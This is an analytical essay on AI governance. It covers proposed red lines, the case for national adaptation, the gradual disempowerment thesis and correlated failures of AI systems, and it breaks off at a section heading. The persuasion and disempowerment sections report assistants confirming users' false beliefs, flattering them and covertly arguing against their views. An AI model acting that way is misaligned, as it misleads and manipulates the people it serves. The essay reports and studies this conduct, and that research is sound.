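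The campaign's proposed ban on persuasion applies only if a system is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and someone uses it to simultaneously manipulate large populations. One of the campaign's cyber examples would cover AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can fix them, which depends on conditions outside the system.

Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, propose that AI must not help anyone carry out intentional mass actions without consent, such as surveillance, control or manipulation of a population. They say that an earlier set of red lines from the IDAIS scientists had nothing equivalent. Each of these bans requires an inspector to add something up, but they differ in what the inspector counts and who would be responsible:

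| Ban | What the inspector counts | Who would probably be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted collection of faces (EU AI Act) | Images collected | The company building the database |
| Mass surveillance (Global Call) | People under surveillance | The agency or firm that runs it |
| Large-scale persuasion (Global Call) | People manipulated at the same time | The operator of the campaign |
| Intentional mass action (Zeng and colleagues) | People targeted without consent | The person directing the action and the AI's provider |
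| Systems that shift beliefs or create attachments at scale (Athens participants) | Affected users of one system | The provider that releases it |

All five still need an identifiable operator or provider. If one political group uses AI to manipulate ten million people, an inspector who can prove it has found a breach of the persuasion ban. If 10,000 groups each manipulate a different thousand people, the total is the same, but no group has manipulated a large population.

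The Athens participants' wording may solve part of this problem. They discussed keeping a system off the market if it can shift beliefs or create attachments on a scale that threatens the autonomy of many of its users. If all 10,000 groups rent the same model, the inspector can count that model's users and hold its provider responsible. So when a few companies supply most of the market, a ban on one system can limit a fairly large total. The ban would not do this if the groups used many different models or ran their own modified copies.

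Even a case against one provider would be difficult to prove. People react differently to the same system, often after a delay, and the participants disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation. They suggested studies that compare what people can do alone, what they can do with AI, and what AI can do by itself. Such studies could measure a system's power to persuade, but a short trial would provide little evidence about how several years of use affects a whole population.

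Red lines that depend on intent leave another gap. Zeng and colleagues concede that AI could gain undue influence over large numbers of people, notably through social media, while following all the rules of the internet. Their ban on intentional mass action would not apply if no one set out to manipulate the population.

### Whether "first" becomes "only"

Supporters present bans as the first stage of a longer process. In an interview for The Trajectory, *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell discussed how states might begin with principles they agree on and then take on harder problems. He also told the US Senate that regulation should respond to present harms and adapt to growing risks. Zeng and colleagues expect governments to keep revising their red lines. No international agreement on AI red lines exists, so nobody can check these predictions against one.

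The proposals so far give some reason for doubt. The 76 experts in the Athens session on red lines identified seven domains. The two closest to the loss of human decision-making, control of critical infrastructure and "human rights & justice", are missing from the six that the campaign found at every workshop. On infrastructure, participants discussed letting AI recommend actions in finance, energy and water management but never carry them out without human intervention. On justice, they discussed forbidding AI to decide criminal sentences. The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists only four concerns, and manipulation is the only one it defines by scale.

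Different groups drew up these lists for different purposes, so the lists do not show that one agenda has shrunk over time. The Global Call also still cites mass surveillance as an example, though mass surveillance is not one of the six domains. But there is reason to expect a narrow treaty, because if negotiators keep only what every party accepts, they will drop proposals that some parties find too burdensome. The Athens participants expected governments to resist limits on automating infrastructure, because slow adoption has economic costs. Limits on ordinary office automation would probably face the same objection.

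Supporters can answer that no agreement would be worse. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Resilience requires clear limits, enforceable governance frameworks* warns that societies without clear limits may come to treat harmful practices as normal. The critics attribute the same danger to an incomplete list of bans, so the two sides disagree about how people respond to a partial agreement compared with none.

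### Diffuse harms that remain outside

Even if governments adopted every ban described here, with its widest wording, several diffuse harms would remain:

- **Loss of work.** Firms could still replace staff with lawful AI systems, however many jobs disappeared in total.
- **Shared errors.** The Athens participants' limits would prevent AI from acting alone in finance. They would not prevent every bank from relying on the same faulty credit model, provided that a person approved each decision.
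- **Nominal oversight.** Global Partners Digital warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Yet the bans it lists concern surveillance, scoring, policing and manipulation, and not the official who approves whatever the screen recommends. The Athens participants doubted that inspectors could reliably distinguish such rubber-stamping from real review, even in military systems.
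- **Voluntary dependence.** Adults may gradually leave more of their decisions to AI without any deception or hidden purpose. Zeng and colleagues leave a related case out of their framework, in which a person misreads an AI's answer and causes a catastrophe, because they cover only risks that AI causes directly.

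## The case that diffuse harms belong to national policy and adaptation

A treaty made up of the proposed bans would still allow firms to replace staff with AI and adults to depend on it. Some people think this is right, and that international obligations should not cover such changes at all. They think each country should deal with them through its own labour law, competition policy and elections, and adjust as the effects appear.

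Few writers defend the whole of this position. The United States government goes further and rejects global governance of AI in general, for sudden disasters as well as slow changes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the most developed case for adapting to AI instead of restricting it, but they want more international cooperation. They call AI "normal" because they think it may transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. Their analysis excludes military AI, so their argument does not count against a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

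### Steps that help and harm at once

Suppose a welfare office lets an AI system decide claims, and applicants wait a day instead of six weeks. The change also removes the officials who used to decide. If a government forbade the loss of those roles, it would give up some of the speed. Bans on helping people make nerve gas are easier to accept, because hardly anyone has a good reason to want such help.

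Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that whole sensitive fields are good categories for restricting AI. An insurer, for example, might use AI to refuse claims, which matters a great deal, and also to read scanned forms, which matters little. They also worry that early rules could freeze business models before anyone knows which ones work. These concerns are reasons to write narrow rules, but not to avoid rules altogether. A government could still require welfare offices to let people appeal automated decisions to a person, while keeping most of the speed of automation.

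Diffuse harms often arise without anyone having done anything wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor trace these risks to people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests and so amplify existing instabilities. A government can respond through national policy, such as paying unemployment benefit or funding retraining, without deciding who was at fault. But a treaty could also oblige governments to protect displaced workers without accusing any employer, because treaties bind states.

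### Whether the changes are harms

A company that runs on AI advice is less clearly harmful than an engineered epidemic. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. Its author could not see how such a future was "normal". People who worry about gradual disempowerment would probably see that future as a stage in the loss of human influence. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people and organisations remain in charge, and controlling AI becomes a growing share of human work.

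Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers could find out how often executives overrule the AI system, and whether they could still run the firm without it. But two people who agreed on these facts might still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. One might care mostly about better decisions, while the other thinks people should run their own institutions even if they do it less well.

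Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They apply it to proposals such as requiring licences to develop certain AI models. The principle seems to be an even stronger objection to a worldwide obligation, which would impose one society's answer on the others.

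The principle supports national choice only if people in each country get to choose. Kahn's railway passengers never did, and a country could likewise hand most of its decisions to AI, one office at a time, without its people ever choosing to. Societies also agree about some diffuse harms. Few people would defend widespread discrimination or the decline of a free press, and Narayanan and Kapoor count both among the serious risks of AI.

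### What resilience means for accumulating risks

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and then risks they call non-catastrophic but systemic. These include entrenched bias, heavy job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They say these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology.

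They compare this shift in focus with Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, but disagree with Kasirzadeh on two points. Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers, such as the people behind a cyberattack, whereas their own concern is "the current path of capitalism". They also think such risks are unlikely to be existential, though still extremely serious.

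Their preferred response is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compared four approaches to governing new technologies:

- **Risk analysis and precaution** come before any harm. Marchant and Stevens thought both suit AI poorly, because people cannot easily identify its risks before they deploy it. Red lines are a form of precaution.
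- **Liability** comes afterwards. It does better, but causes are often uncertain, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products.
- **Resilience** accepts that shocks will come and tries to preserve a society's core values and functions through them.

Marchant and Stevens thus give a second careful argument for adaptation, but it concerns when governments should act. It leaves open whether they should act separately, since a treaty could require every state to build resilience.

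Narayanan and Kapoor's programme begins with protecting the foundations of democracy, including the free press and equitable labour markets. They also propose research funding, transparency rules, early warning systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. They think these measures and international cooperation would help however AI develops. They are more cautious about releasing powerful models openly and spreading authority among several regulators, because these steps could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

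The original essay presented resilience mainly as an answer to catastrophic risks. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says the essay should have been clearer about resilience's role in dealing with "more diffuse risks". The reason it gives is that social effects are hard to predict. The popularity of AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, surprised most observers. Many risks that people had thought imminent, such as AI manipulation of elections, had not materialised. A treaty based on forecasts from a few years earlier might have covered elections and left out companions.

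### Controls that concentrate power

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, export controls on chips, and bans on models that anyone can download and run. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive measures to enforce the limits.

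They also expect such limits to leave fewer suppliers in the market. More applications would then rely on the same model, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Limits meant to prevent one disaster could therefore make correlated failure more likely. The limits would also give a few companies more power, which is one of the diffuse harms.

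An aggregate cap on training compute could have a similar effect. A regulator would have to divide the permitted compute among developers, and the largest could probably pay or lobby for most of it. But this objection applies only to controls on who may build or use AI. It does not apply to other measures, such as requiring ministries to keep enough trained officials to take decisions back from a machine.

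A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, sets out the downsides of measures such as restricting what companies can release, and discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for the whole case, which depends on governments preparing for AI's effects if they do not restrict it.

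### Whether institutions can correct course in time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have decades to adapt. Electric dynamos were common for almost 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and use has grown a great deal since. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will change slowly even if the technology advances quickly.

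Regulators have corrected some problems with automation after they appeared. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think was a big part of why it fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

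In both cases there was something definite to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where it is extremely hard to attribute harm to a product and research remains contested. They concede that market forces arguably failed there and that regulators were slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Most diffuse harms look more like social media, so this view would rely on correction for the harms where correction has the weakest record.

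Slow harm may also weaken the institutions that are supposed to respond, as Kasirzadeh and Bales both argue. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes several such harms, among them the decline of the press and the erosion of social trust. Labour law, for example, partly reflects workers' bargaining power, which falls once employers can do without them. The argument about gradual disempowerment develops this point. Critics of national adaptation need to show only that institutions would weaken faster than they could respond, not that they would collapse.

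Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening these institutions in advance, which would help if governments did it. A treaty would face the same difficulty, because governments would depend on the same legislatures, courts and regulators to carry it out.

### A state that acts alone

Competition between companies has often driven down safety standards, for example in meatpacking, mining and steamboats. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these races ended when regulation forced companies to bear the costs of poor safety. In each case, however, a government had authority over the competitors, and no government has that authority over other states.

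Those who would leave diffuse harms to national policy argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that regulates badly, so each country has its own reason to regulate well. They compare AI with nuclear power, where local fear of accidents produced a strong backlash in many countries and no arms race followed.

This reply works for accidents, but gradual changes can be different. Suppose a rule requiring human review prevents harm worth 3 units a year to a country and costs 1 unit in efficiency, for a net gain of 2. Suppose also that a country with the rule loses business worth *m* to any rival without it. There are two countries:

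- If *m* is 1, each country does better with the rule, whatever the other does. No agreement is necessary.
- If *m* is 4, each does better without it, whatever the other does. Both end up with no rule and no gain, although each would have gained 2 if both had kept it.

The numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, competition defeats the rule when *m* is larger than the rule's net benefit. The value of *m* is probably small for welfare offices, schools and courts, which cannot move abroad, but it could be large for banking, software and call centres. National policy may therefore be enough for some diffuse harms but not others.

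### The American position in September 2026

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said (see also Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The United States would watch the technology closely through its Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

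The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

None of this means the administration opposes all control of AI. Roytburg notes that it had used its powers against Anthropic, stalling the release of one of the company's models. The United States also reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The deal would fit a policy of cooperating on discrete events and leaving the rest to each country, but neither Trump nor Kratsios drew that distinction in these remarks. Trump's stated reason was growth, and he did not argue that national institutions would handle slow harms better.

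Other governments were divided. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's stance even with Xi Jinping's. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but China did not back that call either. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that states should decide on controls at national level, Xinhua reported in Chinese. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was one of the few speakers to dwell on a diffuse harm, warning that AI could deepen inequality. He proposed a global AI hub for shared problems, which is closer to adaptation than to a ban.

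### Evidence that would favour each side

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that talk of an American race with China was about building models, and that they saw no similar rush to adopt AI haphazardly. Kratsios has since said in New Delhi that adoption must not be "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", as Common Dreams reported. But a country can refuse global rules and still keep domestic ones. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens, and in 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

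If governments began to repeal rules on human review or junior jobs and gave foreign competition as the reason, or if firms moved regulated work abroad, that would be good evidence that international obligations are needed. If the European Union kept its stricter rules for years without losing much business, national policy would look sufficient.

The case for adaptation also depends on how quickly countries can correct harms. If a country measured a fall in trainee hiring, changed its taxes or training schemes, and saw hiring recover, that would support adaptation. Another decade of contested research and growing dependence on AI would count against it. A ministry could run a more direct test by handing a sample of decisions back from AI to its officials for a month. If they could no longer do the work, the ministry would have lost its ability to reverse course, perhaps before anyone had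 noticed harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves suggest monitoring how fast people adopt new AI applications, because regulators might intervene too late if consequential uses spread quickly.

These tests would not show whether people want the change. Governments could learn more about this by asking citizens, after they have lived under both arrangements, how much decision-making to hand over. If the answers differed greatly between countries, the case for letting each country choose would be stronger.

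## Gradual disempowerment: the argument, the objections and the measurements

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve human interests largely because they depend on human participation. It warns that AI could remove that dependence step by step, until people no longer have the means to regain their influence. Workers can strike and taxpayers can withhold money, which gives employers and governments reason to listen to them. Anyone who expects national institutions to correct AI's slower harms is assuming that this leverage will last.

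### The argument in six claims

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They have explicit control when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicit influence because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
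4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If all of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument depends on implicit influence, which people have without trying. An employer who treats workers too badly loses them. A ruler needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. Culture has depended on people too, since beliefs that led their followers to starve would die out with them.

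AI could change this in all three domains. Firms would replace workers wherever a machine does the job better or more cheaply, and people without wages would matter less as customers. AI systems would produce much of what people read and act as companions to many people, and ideas could spread between machines regardless of whether those ideas were good for humans. Governments could use AI to draft and administer laws and keep order, with fewer people in a position to object.

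People might try to protect their jobs through politics. But the companies that profit from replacing them would have more money for lobbying and advertising, and a public accustomed to AI might object less. New laws could then speed up the replacement, which would make those companies even richer.

Each replacement of people with AI would be lawful and would make sense to whoever decided on it. A bank that kept its loan officers while its rivals automated would have higher costs and take longer to answer applicants, and might lose its customers. A ban on AI systems that escape human control would not stop this process, because it can happen without any system seeking power or disobeying.

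### A government that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues use taxation as an example. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and give them a say. States funded by oil have often governed without their citizens' consent, and states funded by AI profits could do the same.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year in tax, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from company profits. AI companies then replace most workers. Tax revenue doubles to 200, with 20 from people and 180 from AI companies.

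- **A strike.** If a strike stops a tenth of what people pay, the government used to lose 8% of its revenue. It now loses 1%.
- **Schools.** A programme that costs 5 and raises people's tax payments by a tenth used to bring in 8, so it paid for itself. It now brings in 2.
- **Power stations.** Spending the same 5 on electricity for data centres, if it raises the AI companies' payments by a tenth, brings in 18.

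The figures are invented. This government can afford schools more easily than before, but it has lost a financial reason to build them. Other reasons remain, including elections, courts and officials' sense of duty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, but Norwegians still staff the army, the ministries and most of the economy. In the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues, AI would take over much of that work as well, and a government could ignore protesters with less fear that its police would side with them.

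### Whether owners would keep control

One objection to the thesis is that people can own things without working. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the fullest published case against the thesis, although its author calls it rough notes from a couple of days' reading. The author argues that if human labour loses its value, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among systems that anyone can copy might push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax whatever was left. The podcaster Rob Wiblin put a similar objection to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

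On this view, a few people would gain power, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. The essay's author guesses that, if developers solve alignment (the technical problem of making AI systems do what their users intend), everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

That leaves many people who own little. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI triples output to 300, but wages fall to 15 and owners receive 285. All income still goes to humans, but workers have a quarter of what they had. A 20% tax on the owners' income would raise 57, and if the government paid that to the workers, they would have 72, more than their original 60. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that the owners' share of income may rise greatly and compare ways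 to redistribute the gains. Whether such a tax would pass depends on what non-owners can achieve with their votes once they can no longer threaten to strike.

Kulveit answered the ownership objection in a 2026 post, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. Economists usually assume that people have fairly stable preferences and that someone enforces their property rights. Kulveit doubts that either would hold after AGI. Parents can usually change a five-year-old's preferences, often just by pointing out consequences, and far more capable AI systems might be able to change adults' preferences in a similar way. Property is often a row in a database that a state or company runs, and it ultimately depends on the state's willingness to use force, so owners would have to rely for protection on a state that no longer needed them.

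This is a good reason not to treat ownership as permanent, but it doesn't explain why a state would turn against owners who still have close ties to its leaders. The critic finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had honest AI advisers. Concentration of power therefore seems the better-supported outcome. Most people would lose influence either way, but if power passes to identifiable people and companies, tax and competition law can be applied to them.

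### Whether honest AI advice would prevent it

The essay argues that leaders could ask truthful AI systems where their decisions were leading. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, they could sustain an agreement not to compete too hard. A slow process also gives people time to understand it, so the essay favors postponing much of the work on the problem until AI can help. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

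Duvenaud answers that competition could leave everyone worse off even if each person's AI were perfectly loyal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives some experimental support to the weaker claim that loyalty to one person can harm another. It simulated an AI assistant, the person it helped and a bystander in small grid worlds. When the assistant could intervene directly, it reduced the bystander's ability to affect events in 96% of worlds if it tried to infer and serve the person's goal, and in 27% if it tried to maximise the person's own ability to affect events. These rates are weak evidence about real economies, but the gap between them suggests that the choice of objective matters a great deal.

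People might also avoid honest advice. In the essay's attempt at the strongest version of the thesis, customers treat warnings as attacks on their status and prefer AI systems that play down the danger. A minority keeps using truthful systems, but its share of wealth shrinks because it deploys AI more cautiously.

### Whether people would resist

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the thesis one of the smarter arguments on AI risk but remains far from convinced. He points out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but this hardly ever happens because people rarely collude that well. AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude either, so he expects checks and balances to last.

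Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and governments that each act alone, much like the travellers whose separate choices left Ithaca without a train, so this objection is weaker against their argument than it would be against a story about a coordinated takeover. Cowen's other question, when humans were ever in control, is harder to answer. If people have never had much say over the economy or culture, researchers need to establish how much say people did have before measuring a loss.

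Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People in these scenarios are mostly passive, whereas workers have resisted new technology in the past. In England, textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12 and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control of deployment, which would make a uniform, worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

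These are serious omissions, though the historical cases don't all favour the critics. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers could strike effectively because studios needed scripts, but the thesis is about what happens when employers stop needing people. Resistance would have to succeed while employers still needed workers' labour. Jedlička also imagines people whose livelihoods depend on AI forming a bloc to defend its expansion, which is close to the political pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička doesn't predict a safe outcome either, and expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

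### Whether the loss would be permanent

People who lose influence might later recover it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss would be permanent because people would also lose the strikes, taxes and votes with which they might reverse it. They do not estimate how likely this is. When they published a version at a machine learning conference, they gave it a stronger title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, but in the abstract they still say only that the dynamic "could lead" to an irreversible loss.

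Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment have made it a priority to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and to measure which remedies work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Without a definition or a threshold, negotiators could not write a bright-line ban on it.

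The tax example has the same weakness as the wider argument. It identifies an incentive that would fade, but not how much governments' behaviour depends on it today or how quickly that behaviour would change without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a plausible account of the direction of the pressures, but does not show that they would overcome elections, unions, courts and self-interested owners everywhere and permanently.

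### What researchers found in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the assistant they studied. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with only four levels.

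The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone:

- **Reality distortion.** The user could come away with false beliefs, for instance because the assistant confirms that intelligence agencies are following them. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is "toxic". Severe cases were rarer, but more common than one in 10,000.
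- **Action distortion.** The user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word. Severe cases were again between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

These ratings measure potential harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer still. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values and often regretted it ("it wasn't me"). The authors think the true rates are higher, because few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. They calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

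About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, even within the riskiest subjects, with a sharp overall rise around June 2025. The researchers could not say why, but the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

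Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the worry that people may not choose honest advisers. Approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests they had not noticed. It was well below average when they had acted against their values.

The study covers less of AI's effect on society than its title might suggest. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This excludes someone who merely loses a skill or who gladly leaves the bookkeeping to AI. Yet the process Kulveit and colleagues describe consists largely of such willing handovers, so the study's disempowerment rates could fall to zero while the economy needed fewer and fewer people. Software development made up about 40% of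 the conversations and scored lowest, although it is an obvious place for AI to take over paid work.

The authors do suggest a connection. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the teams' output departs from what their human members value, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. A sample of single conversations from one week can't test this.

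### Persuasion, open and covert

AI could also reduce people's influence by changing what they want, and several large experiments have found that it is persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI changed views more than the experts did and was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. The researchers attribute its advantage to speed and volume. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

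On this evidence, some systems are already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, which is one condition of the Global Call's persuasion ban. None of these experiments tested the other condition, mass manipulation.

Participants in these studies entered conversations that were meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a slow, hidden influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

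| Group | Change in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| An ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |
| An ordinary chatbot only | Comparison group | Comparison group |

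A single open conversation thus had about ten times the effect, in standard deviations, of eight weeks of covert argument. Because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument, the authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

Their result is the best direct evidence against one slow mechanism, in which a company quietly biases a general-purpose assistant and public opinion follows. It agrees with Tadepalli (2026), who in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* found no evidence of highly persuasive AI working on the public outside the laboratory, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise cautions that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into actual influence.

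The experiment covered one policy and lasted eight weeks. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, it would reach six or seven points in a year, but it could just as easily level off or fade. Even one point could matter in a close referendum if most voters used the same biased assistant. Under the cultural part of the thesis, people's tastes and loyalties could also shift without anyone arguing with them, because AI makes most of what they watch or because they confide in it instead of in friends. A study of attitudes to an economic policy would not measure either effect.

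### Indicators of human influence

Conversations and opinions are only indirect evidence of whether large institutions still need people and respond to them, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mainly want to know. They propose tracking labour's share of national income, which in 2025 they put at about 60% in the United States. They also propose tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much popular culture it produces, and how much democratic procedures still affect policy.

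None of these would be decisive alone. Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between companies, and people can remain secure if governments redistribute the gains. It can also stay high while managers approve whatever a machine recommends, particularly if they have lost the skill to review it. Several measurements together could do more to separate the thesis from its rivals:

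| Measurement | If everyone loses influence | If owners gain it | If societies adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Falls | Falls | Holds up, or falls while redistribution makes up the loss |
| Whether policy follows majority opinion | Less and less | Less, and it follows owners' wishes instead | About as much as before |
| Whether owners can redirect companies that AI runs | Less and less | Yes | Yes, within the law |
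| Attempts to take decisions back from AI | Fail even with owners' and officials' support | Succeed if owners support them | Succeed if voters support them |

Labour's share of income can't show whether everyone is losing influence or owners are gaining it, but the results of attempts to reverse the change can. If voters in a country where few people worked for wages repeatedly won higher taxes on AI companies, or returned decisions to human officials over the owners' objections, that would be strong evidence against the gradual disempowerment thesis. If such attempts kept failing in different countries, even when leaders wanted them to succeed, that would strongly support it.

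By then it might be too late to act, so smaller, earlier reversals are worth recording. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that studies following the same systems over several years might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. Such studies would need records that go back far enough. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to look for their trend in conversations that users had chosen to rate.

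## Whether permitted systems fail together

Gradual disempowerment would take years, but a correlated failure could do its damage in a day, even if every system involved had passed its safety tests. Testing one system shows how often it fails, but not whether it fails on the same days, or for the same people, as the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes cascading failures across connected infrastructure among AI's systemic risks, which can arise without any single system behaving badly.

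### The same average with different bad days

Suppose a country's hospitals, banks and ministries run 100 AI systems, and each system fails on 1% of days. On an average day one system is down. That is true whether or not the failures are connected, but the connection makes a great difference to how bad the worst days are. For N systems, the variance of the number that fail on a given day is

N × s² × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

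Here s is the standard deviation for a single system, and r is the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if failures are unrelated and 1 if the systems always fail together. In the example, s² is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, and the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation of the total:

| Correlation (r) | Average number down | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated failures) | 1 | About 1 |
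| 0.3 | 1 | About 5.5 |
| 1 (one shared model) | 1 | About 10 |

Suppose 100 organisations each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days, and the country can cope with ten failures at once. If the failures are independent, more than ten systems would fail together on fewer than one day in 100 million. If all the organisations use one model and it fails for all of them at once, this would happen three or four times a year. A ban on systems that fail on more than 1% of days would allow either arrangement. Tightening the limit to 0.1% would still allow all 100 systems to fail together about once every three years.

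Even a regulator who knew r would not know how often all the systems fail at once. Suppose three suppliers each serve about a third of the organisations, and each supplier fails independently on 1% of days. The average correlation is about 0.33, and all 100 systems go down together on one day in a million. Suppose instead that each system still fails on 1% of days, but a third of its failures come from one fault that all the systems share. The average correlation is again about 0.33, but all 100 go down together about once in 300 days.

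### How researchers came to study shared algorithms

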